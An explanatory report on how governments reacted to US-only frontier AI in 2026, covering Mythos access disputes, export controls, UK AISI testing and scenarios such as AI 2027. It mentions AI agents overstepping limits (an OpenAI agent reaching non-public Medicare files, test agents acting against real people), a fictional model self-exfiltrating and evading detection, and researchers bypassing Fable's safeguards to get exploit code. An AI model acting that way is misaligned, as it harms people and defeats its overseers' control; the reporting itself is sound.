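# How governments react when one country develops frontier AI alone: access disputes, calls for a pause, and summits

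## Why one country's AI development concerns other governments

A handful of companies, most in the United States and the rest mainly in China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Other governments may learn about a new system late, see only a weaker version, or not see it at all, but it will still affect their economies, computer networks and armed forces. They can ask for access, build their own systems, threaten the leading country, or call for the work to stop.

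### Frontier models and who may use them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because the definition is relative, a model does not stay at the frontier for long. CFG, a Brussels think tank, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows 16- to 25-fold in two years, so a country that still trains at the leading scale of two years ago is behind by about that factor.

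The best-known American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best-known Chinese one is DeepSeek. Developers in other countries are far behind. *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, is a story about European AI policy that recounts real events up to June 2026 and is fiction after that. By its figures, the United States hosted 80 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 and Europe hosted 5 per cent. DeepSeek's newest model trailed the American frontier by at least six months, and Mistral, the French company on which European hopes rest, had fallen further behind. France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Canada are middle powers in AI, meaning states that have diplomatic or industrial weight but no leading frontier developer.

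Whether a foreign government can examine a model depends on how the developer has released it. Anyone with an account can use a public model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The developer or its government chooses who can use a restricted model. Only the developer can use an internal model, and every public model was internal first.

Claude Mythos is an example of the middle category, a withheld model, which exists but which a given foreign government may not test or use. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of unknown security holes, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. The company then gave it only to a group of partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could repair software before attackers caught up. The UK was the only European government invited to test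 Mythos, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. The model was therefore withheld from the French and German governments but not from the British. By June a select group of Europeans had been promised access, but while their lawyers were still working through the contracts, Anthropic was already training the successor.

### Power, harm and dependence

Other governments have three reasons to object when one country develops frontier AI alone: a shift of power, harm that crosses borders, and dependence on a supplier that can cut off their access.

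Other governments worry that a country with a lead in AI could gain a lead in weapons, espionage and economic output all at once. At the extreme, that country would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Arguments for this extreme usually depend on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack, and whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* doubts that a lead would be decisive, because any new weapon would still have to contend with the existing balance of deterrence, but grants that the mere perception of a coming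 advantage might set off an arms race.

That concession describes a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond, even if neither side wants a war. In *AI 2027* the White House tightens its restrictions on chip exports and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres in case the American lead shrinks. Officials in Beijing conclude that a small gap in AI will soon become a critical military gap, and the hawks among them urge action against Taiwan, where most of the American chips come from. Each government would call its own preparations defensive. AI probably makes the dilemma worse than tanks do, because the same data centre can train a medical or a military model, and other governments can't tell which from satellite photographs.

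One country's AI development can harm others even if that country has no hostile intentions. Mythos found security holes in software that runs in both French and American hospitals, and a thief who stole such a model could attack both. Developers could also lose control of a system, so that it pursues goals they did not intend and they cannot stop it. One of the fictional models in *AI 2027* can break into outside servers, install copies of itself there and evade detection. Those servers could be in any country, so other countries bear part of the risk without having a say in whether the model is run.

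Dependence on another country's AI went from an academic concern to a summit topic in June 2026, when the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Western allies arrived unsettled at that month's summit in France, and that Europe's fear of an American "kill switch" had been confirmed. In Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026), former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, which others can unplug if they control it. The EU and several European governments still joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI, that same month, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

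Allies seem to worry most about depending on the leading country, and rivals about its power. German firms run on American systems, but a German chancellor does not expect an American attack. China has much less access to lose, because the United States already applies export controls (legal rules requiring government permission before foreigners can obtain a good or technology, or access to it) to advanced chips, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called the chip ban his company's main problem. Beijing is left to fear how Washington might use its lead. The evidence is stronger for allies' fears, which European politicians have stated in public, than for China's, since the Chinese deliberations above were imagined by American authors. Both allies and rivals worry about harm that crosses borders, and this is the concern on which they can most easily make the same demand.

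### The pause summits in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese pursuer, DeepCent. By May 2027 a model called Agent-3 is doing much of OpenBrain's research, and the company keeps it in-house. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence partners, the Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3 because it wants their goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict. By September OpenBrain has a newer model, Agent-4. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times* in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that Agent-4 may be working against them.

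The original describes the foreign reaction in two sentences. Allies are outraged to realise that they have been "carefully placated with glimpses of obsolete models". European leaders accuse the United States of having built a rogue AGI and call summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China take part. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

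Other governments can end up with an outdated model even if nobody deliberately gives them one. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a model that was current at the start of September is, at the earlier pace of progress, about four years out of date by the end of the month. China, one of the petitioning governments, may also be thinking about power when it talks about rogue AI. China's DeepCent is two months behind and losing ground, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that fear of losing the race gives China a natural interest in arms control.

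The summits produce no visible result. The story then splits into two endings. In one, a joint committee of company and government figures votes six to four to slow OpenBrain down. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment (an AI having the wrong goals), without mentioning the foreign governments. In the other ending, the race continues.

Nor does the text say what the summits want stopped, and the words people use for such demands differ in what they would require:

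| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A temporary stop to developing models above some level of capability or computing power | OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to put Agent-4 on ice until it has finished its tests |
| Slowdown | A lower pace, without a stop | OpenBrain switches to a more transparent model that speeds up research 20-fold, where Agent-4 managed 70-fold |
| Moratorium | A pause agreed between states, for a set time or until stated conditions are met | American diplomats in the scenario ask whether the United States and China could both halt research until they understood a threat from rogue AI |
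| Red line | A specific behaviour or use that states agree to forbid, whatever else continues | States ban fully autonomous lethal weapons and go on training models as before |

A scenario describes one path in enough detail for readers to say where they think it goes wrong. It is not an observation, and it has no probability attached. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people. They call their forecast up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than the rest and think that events in 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. Even if each step is plausible, the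 whole sequence is improbable. Readers can still draw a conditional conclusion from the October episode. If a developer speeds up its own research that much and keeps its newest model internal, an access agreement that begins at public release will only show allies models that are already out of date.

A review in Inference Magazine disputes the scenario's premise that superhuman programmers would make AI research five times faster. The reviewer thinks laboratories are shorter of computing power for experiments than of people to write code, and estimates a gain of between 20 per cent and a factor of three. At a factor of three, a month's delay would set an ally back three months of progress, which is irritating but would hardly make a model obsolete. The reviewer also finds the scenario's great powers "extremely unrealistic", since real ones fear instability and would want to verify each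 other's capabilities. These are good objections to the scenario's speed and brinkmanship. They weaken the part about allies less, because Mythos opened a gap between those with access and those without, even in the absence of runaway research.

Scenarios can also influence the events they describe. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that readers generally took AI 2027 as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, was one of those readers. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know.

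### *Europe 2031* and its critics

European writers have mostly imagined a different problem, in which the United States uses its power to pressure Europe. In *White flag festival*, a 2025 scenario from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, Trump blocks special European taxes on AI products by threatening to leave NATO. *Europe 2031*, published in mid-June 2026, explores the same fear at length through Caroline Dubois, a fictional trade official at the European Commission.

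The scenario starts from a real executive order that asks American developers to let their government examine the strongest models for up to thirty days before release. In the fiction, this grows into a review that delays the best cyber models by two to six months for European customers. In April 2029 Washington begins rationing use and sorts countries into three tiers. Most of Europe is in the middle tier, whose hundred or so members may together use no more than 25 per cent of any American provider's frontier capacity. Europe alone had been using nearly that much, so its supply roughly halves. The EU's one countermeasure, a painful one, is to restrict exports by ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines for printing the most advanced chips, but too few member states vote for it. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to cut Europe off from American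 AI entirely. The main story ends before the leaders decide.

Nobody holds a pause summit in *Europe 2031*. In the epilogue, an interviewer asks Dubois whether she ever considered slowing AI development, and she says she would have done it if Europe had been able to. She thinks that with real leverage, Europe could perhaps have forced Washington and Beijing to slow down, or at least to talk. The allies who demand a stop in *AI 2027* instead bargain for supply in *Europe 2031*. These aims conflict because the more a country's firms rely on American models, the more that country stands to lose by asking for a halt.

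The American cut-off of June 2026 came two days after the scenario was published. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, noted that the scenario did not have access blocked until 2029, and collected objections from European specialists. Most concern the proposed remedy, which is to build data centres in Europe very fast and let American companies own many of them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejected copying the American approach because of its consequences for safety. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said that American partnerships would give a false sense of security, and preferred to build on European strengths such as lithography and chip packaging. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that few European firms can build at that scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to an American data centre on European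 soil. That answers Meyers only in part, because cutting the power would give a government a bargaining threat but not a model.

The portrayal of Brussels also drew criticism. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe said it was unfair to depict Commission officials as out of touch with AI. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface, however, agreed that Europeans had been too quick to dismiss competition at the frontier.

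A commenter on *Europe 2031: a response and call for open ended inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the scenario's premise of a race. A race ranks everyone on a single axis, so Europe's large market, skilled people and industrial capacity count only if they raise its rank. The commenter thought this was why the scenario's ending treats ASML, the one bottleneck on which both rivals depend, as something for Washington to seize rather than as Europe's strongest source of leverage. A defender replied in the same thread that the scenario is meant as a warning, comparing it to a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report. That is fair, but whether a middle power has any say at all depends on the ASML question. The scenario resolves it by assuming that the member states would split and that the United States could do without ASML for longer than Europe could do without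 American AI. Juijn and colleagues make the first assumption believable by going through the countries one by one, with Italy abstaining and Poland and the Baltic states afraid of Russia. They support the second only with a stockpile of machines and know-how that Washington has built up through its partners in Taiwan.

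## What foreign governments are shown, and how they learn the rest

A government has to know what AI another country has before it can bargain over that AI or object to it. It can learn this in six ways, but the developer or the developer's home government can block or delay most of them.

| Route | What a government learns | When | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | What the model can do, sometimes with its safeguards removed | Before release | The developer or its home government |
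| Company briefings | What the company chooses to tell | When the company chooses | The developer |
| System cards (reports that developers publish on a model's tests and risks) | Selected results | Usually at release | The developer |
| Intelligence | Possibly internal plans, or the model itself | Possibly long before release | The developer's security staff and its home government |
| Leaks | Usually a decision or a quarrel, seldom a measurement | Days to months afterwards | Nobody entirely, though fear of reprisal keeps sources quiet |
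| Incidents | What a system did on one occasion | Often weeks or months afterwards | Nobody entirely, though a company that finds out first can delay the news |

### Tests, system cards and briefings

Of the open routes, only testing lets a government measure a model for itself. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, a level no model had managed before April 2025. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. The model took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show what the model could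 do against a well-guarded one. Other governments could read the figures AISI published, but only AISI could choose the tests.

Testers can also see things that customers don't. CAISI, the American government's testing body, said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also said that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can use those versions to see what a thief could do with the model.

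Most governments get much less. Ten government bodies, including those of Australia, Canada, France, Japan and Kenya, belong to an international network on AI measurement. NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI, and its *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes the network and the list of good testing practices it has published. Those practices don't help a government much if it can't get access to the model.

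System cards partly fill the gap, because they sometimes include outsiders' findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a related model with stronger safeguards, both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. A Japanese official who reads those cards is therefore relying on British testers and on the developer's choice of what to publish. If AISI loses access, the cards will probably become less informative for everyone.

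Briefings can come earlier than a model card, and a company can be franker in private, but officials can't check what they hear. AISI says it talks with the developers every day, but those conversations did not get it access to the model it lacked in September 2026.

### The dispute over British access

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the year of the first AI safety summit. AISI later announced that it had signed an agreement with its American counterpart, then also called the AI Safety Institute, to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said its work was rooted in partnerships with the leading companies (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports that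 he told The Times the same month that Britain would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but they were still voluntary in October 2026.

Britain had no legal right to test Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to widen access. At almost the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro.

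On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of Astra fits that claim only if American testers had already finished with the model. Otherwise the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

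The British government's public reply was mild. The Cabinet Office said that AI risks cross borders and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models, but unnamed officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that in a speech on 12 October he credited talks at the UN General Assembly in New York and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

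The Telegraph had reported the day before that Washington had reversed its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

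Some of this is on the record. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations only, and AISI repeated in a letter that nobody outside the United States had it. The Cabinet Office vouched for the Astra test, and Narayan for the testing of Argon. The report of the White House request rests on unnamed sources, but it is probably true because they come from both sides. Politico cited a senior American official and a second person familiar with the matter, and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

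Two further claims have weaker support. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not said so, and according to Bloomberg's account in NDTV Profit, the company gave AISI no explanation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, as the second model in a month that Anthropic refused to share with AISI. Kelly infers this from Politico's report of the request, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed that it had kept the September models from AISI.

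The reversal is also less clear than the headlines suggest. Narayan said that Britain had worked to "retain" its access, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model besides the one from Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out. The model Narayan named is Google's, whereas the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's story.

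Later evidence supports at least the part about OpenAI. At the start of December, AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated network that had taken five months to build. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours, and that AISI said the test was beaten the first time it was used. The results show that AISI had OpenAI's newest models by then, but not that it had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did. Neither the speech nor the December results show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

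When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. Both remarks are reasonable. AISI finds faults that developers want to fix, and by Transformer's count it has almost six times CAISI's funding, so the companies and Washington have a reason to keep it involved. But AISI would have no legal remedy if the same office made a second request.

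Access is also useful only if the tester can run its tests. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its evaluation work until the week of 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 on launch day, the highest-risk cyber tests would have had to wait a month.

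Britain still had better access than its neighbours. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received the earlier Mythos 5 only after a three-month delay, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*.

### What CAISI publishes

Governments without a tester like AISI depend more on what its American counterpart, CAISI, makes public, and CAISI has made less public since June 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented Trump's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. His office later made the request about British testers. A White House spokeswoman neither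 confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

If CAISI received such an order, it did not stop publishing immediately. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later and covered a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, so joint British-American testing had also continued. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked in August why CAISI had been unable to publish model assessments, but his main complaint was that the latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

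By November the centre's silence seems to have been more general. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as having no permanent leader and having stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's term for AI in general. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one exception from October, a chemistry test that the centre had developed with Scale AI, though it was released by Scale. Most likely, the order was real but allowed the centre to publish cyber findings on Chinese models, and publication later stopped.

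Foreign officials probably never got much information from CAISI about unreleased American systems, so they lost little of it in the halt. Every CAISI report cited by Khanna or in Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) is about a Chinese model.

Foreign governments did lose a way to compare models. In the July report, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. Readers could compare these results with the average of 22 that Mythos Preview, an American model, had reached in April, and see both how far the Chinese model trailed and how fast the American ones were improving. Without such reports, a ministry has to rely on each developer's account of its own model or wait for AISI to publish, so Britain's access matters to countries that have none.

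The American rules for judging models are also closed to outsiders. Budd explains that Trump's order makes the tests of cyber capability classified and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the wider framework for reviewing models before release. It was unclear in August whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access. An ally may therefore learn that Washington has cleared a model but not what tests the model had to pass.

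A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and American officials may want time to repair their own systems before telling anyone else. These concerns justify withholding methods and unpatched vulnerabilities, but they are weaker reasons to hide a model's overall score or the standard it had to meet. Five American senators argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written after the June export controls, that opaque decisions would lead allies to question whether American systems would be available when needed.

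### Spies and leaks

Espionage can give a government more than a test does, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without asking anyone. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the few people who know the full abilities of OpenBrain's Agent-2 include dozens of American officials and the Chinese spies inside the company, so China is better informed than America's allies. China later steals the model.

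It is hard to say how far this holds in reality, because intelligence services don't publish what they know. An ally caught spying has more to lose than a rival does, because it also shares intelligence with the country it is spying on. Testing and intelligence can also overlap in a friendlier way. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025.

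Leaks have mostly been about policy. The Financial Times, Politico and the Wall Street Journal relied on unnamed sources for their stories about Mythos 5.1, the White House request and CAISI's reports. Other governments learned from those stories that somebody was keeping something from them, but the stories included no measurements of what Mythos 5.1 can do. Officials would still have to ask Anthropic or Washington for those.

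### The Medicare files

Australia learned about an American AI system because the system had accessed a government website. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, about three months after the intrusion.

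An incident reveals how an agent behaves on a real network when it is not being tested, which a test can miss. But a single incident gives little evidence of how often the same model would do this or what else it could reach. Officials can inspect the portal's own records, but OpenAI holds the agent's instructions and the record of its reasoning, so the government needs the company's help to find out why the agent went there.

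The case then went to a parliamentary hearing. Lawmakers can use a hearing to press a company in public on when it knew and why it waited, but they can't use it to examine the model. By September the government was asking about something an agent had done in June, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 Astra.

The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department in the autumn of 2026. These attacks differ from the Australian case because a human attacker using AI has no reason to notify the victim, who may never learn which model was involved.

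In his October speech, Narayan cited the Australian incident and announced that Britain would draw up procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected. These procedures would help Britain respond once it learned of an incident, but they would not make a foreign company report one sooner.

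## How allies respond when access is cut off

Two decisions kept American allies from using frontier models in the first half of 2026. In April, Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and every partner it named was American. In June, the American government ordered the company to withhold two newer models from all foreigners. Anthropic could give more allies access to Mythos Preview when they asked, and did so after eight weeks, but it could not exempt anyone from the government's order.

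### Project Glasswing and the banks

On 7 April, Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Everyone else had to wait because the company had not yet built safeguards to stop attackers from misusing the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

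Some of the partners' fixes also protect outsiders. A German bank, for example, is safer once Microsoft has fixed Windows. But the bank also runs software it wrote itself, which no American partner will check. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. A bank outside the programme was therefore losing time it needed to fix its own software.

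Financial authorities reacted within days. The Bank of England planned to discuss Mythos with banks, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026). European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors prepared to question banks about their defences, a source told Reuters (Insurance Journal, *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model*, 2026). Singapore's regulator urged banks to close security holes, and South Korean agencies met to discuss a response (Insurance Journal, *Asia Regulators Raise Scrutiny on Banks Amid Mythos AI Fears*, 2026). Japan's finance minister announced a meeting on 24 April with the country's three largest banks, its central bank and the Tokyo Stock Exchange (Reuters, *Japan’s financial watchdog to meet top banks to discuss Mythos AI model*, 2026).

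None of these authorities could give a bank the model. The ECB summoned the banks it supervises on 25 May, and under the EU's rules on digital resilience it can demand repair plans and simulated cyberattacks. But ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that those rules don't require supervisors to get banks the tools for such tests.

Others wanted access for themselves. Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos so they could test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). His worry was partly commercial, since American banks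 were already testing their systems with Mythos. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported, citing sources, that European banks would get the model within days or weeks. In mid-May, Japan's three largest banks were about to receive it, according to OECD's *Japanese Megabanks to Access Anthropic's Mythos AI, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

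On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how many European banks were among them. It said that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. A power company or a maker of widely used software would reach that number more easily than a small country's tax office.

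### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5.

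At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Legal commentators considered this the first use of export controls on a live AI service rather than on goods such as chips, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski.

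Researchers at Amazon had prompted the dispute by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named eight models that it said had reproduced the exploit, so others could check the claim.

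Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that any reversal would probably apply to all countries. City AM also reported that Washington had originally aimed to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them. If so, an exemption for Britain would have defeated the purpose of the order.

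Emergency talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department on 15 June ended without a deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined parts of them remotely from the G7 summit in Evian, France. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, reports that European leaders at the summit met Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but did not discuss the order or reach a conclusion on access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give certain countries access to the most capable models, but the allies left without one.

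The administration relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, of which there were around 100 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it interrupted harmless programming work more often.

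Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after almost three weeks. Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations that the federal government had approved, according to Newsday (2026), while Anthropic negotiated with Washington about foreign partners. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, but the order took that away days later. At the start of July, a Commission spokesman said the EU was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

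OpenAI's customers faced a similar restriction without any export order. On 26 June the company said it would temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the American government, because the administration had asked it to. So after lifting the controls on Anthropic, the administration could still keep a model from foreigners through an informal request. It used the same method in September, when it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

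### The American case and the allied objections

| Point in dispute | American case | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies could misuse the models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons (Sobhan) | Weaker models, one of them Chinese, could already do what the Amazon report described (Anthropic) |
| Defence | American systems should be secure first, because American companies built the models | Allies also use the models to repair software, and Western networks become less safe without them (security experts in an open letter, City AM) |
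| Procedure | The government must be able to act at once, and to reimpose controls if a company breaks its commitments | The order gave no details of the danger (Anthropic), and outsiders cannot see the criteria (RUSI) |
| Alliances | Europe should build its own industry. Trump said it was "losing their way entrepreneurially" (Axios) | Unexplained restrictions push allies to build costly duplicates (University of Surrey) |

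Anthropic's own statements support part of the American case. The company says Mythos 5 exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also says that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around safeguards. A government that believes both claims has a reason to examine the safeguards before hundreds of millions of people can use the model.

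Nationality was a poor way to decide who was dangerous. The order shut out security staff at Mercedes-Benz and foreign engineers at Anthropic, and if the company had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable. Officials probably used export law because it allowed them to act within hours. If they wanted the models withdrawn altogether, the nationality rule was only a means to that end. But that doesn't explain why the government chose only American organisations on 26 June, when it was deciding which ones to trust with Mythos 5.

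Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one, so foreign governments worried about where AI is heading gained nothing from the cut-off, even though it kept a powerful model out of use for weeks. Chatham House also argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves the United States no better prepared for a cross-border shock, such as a financial crash.

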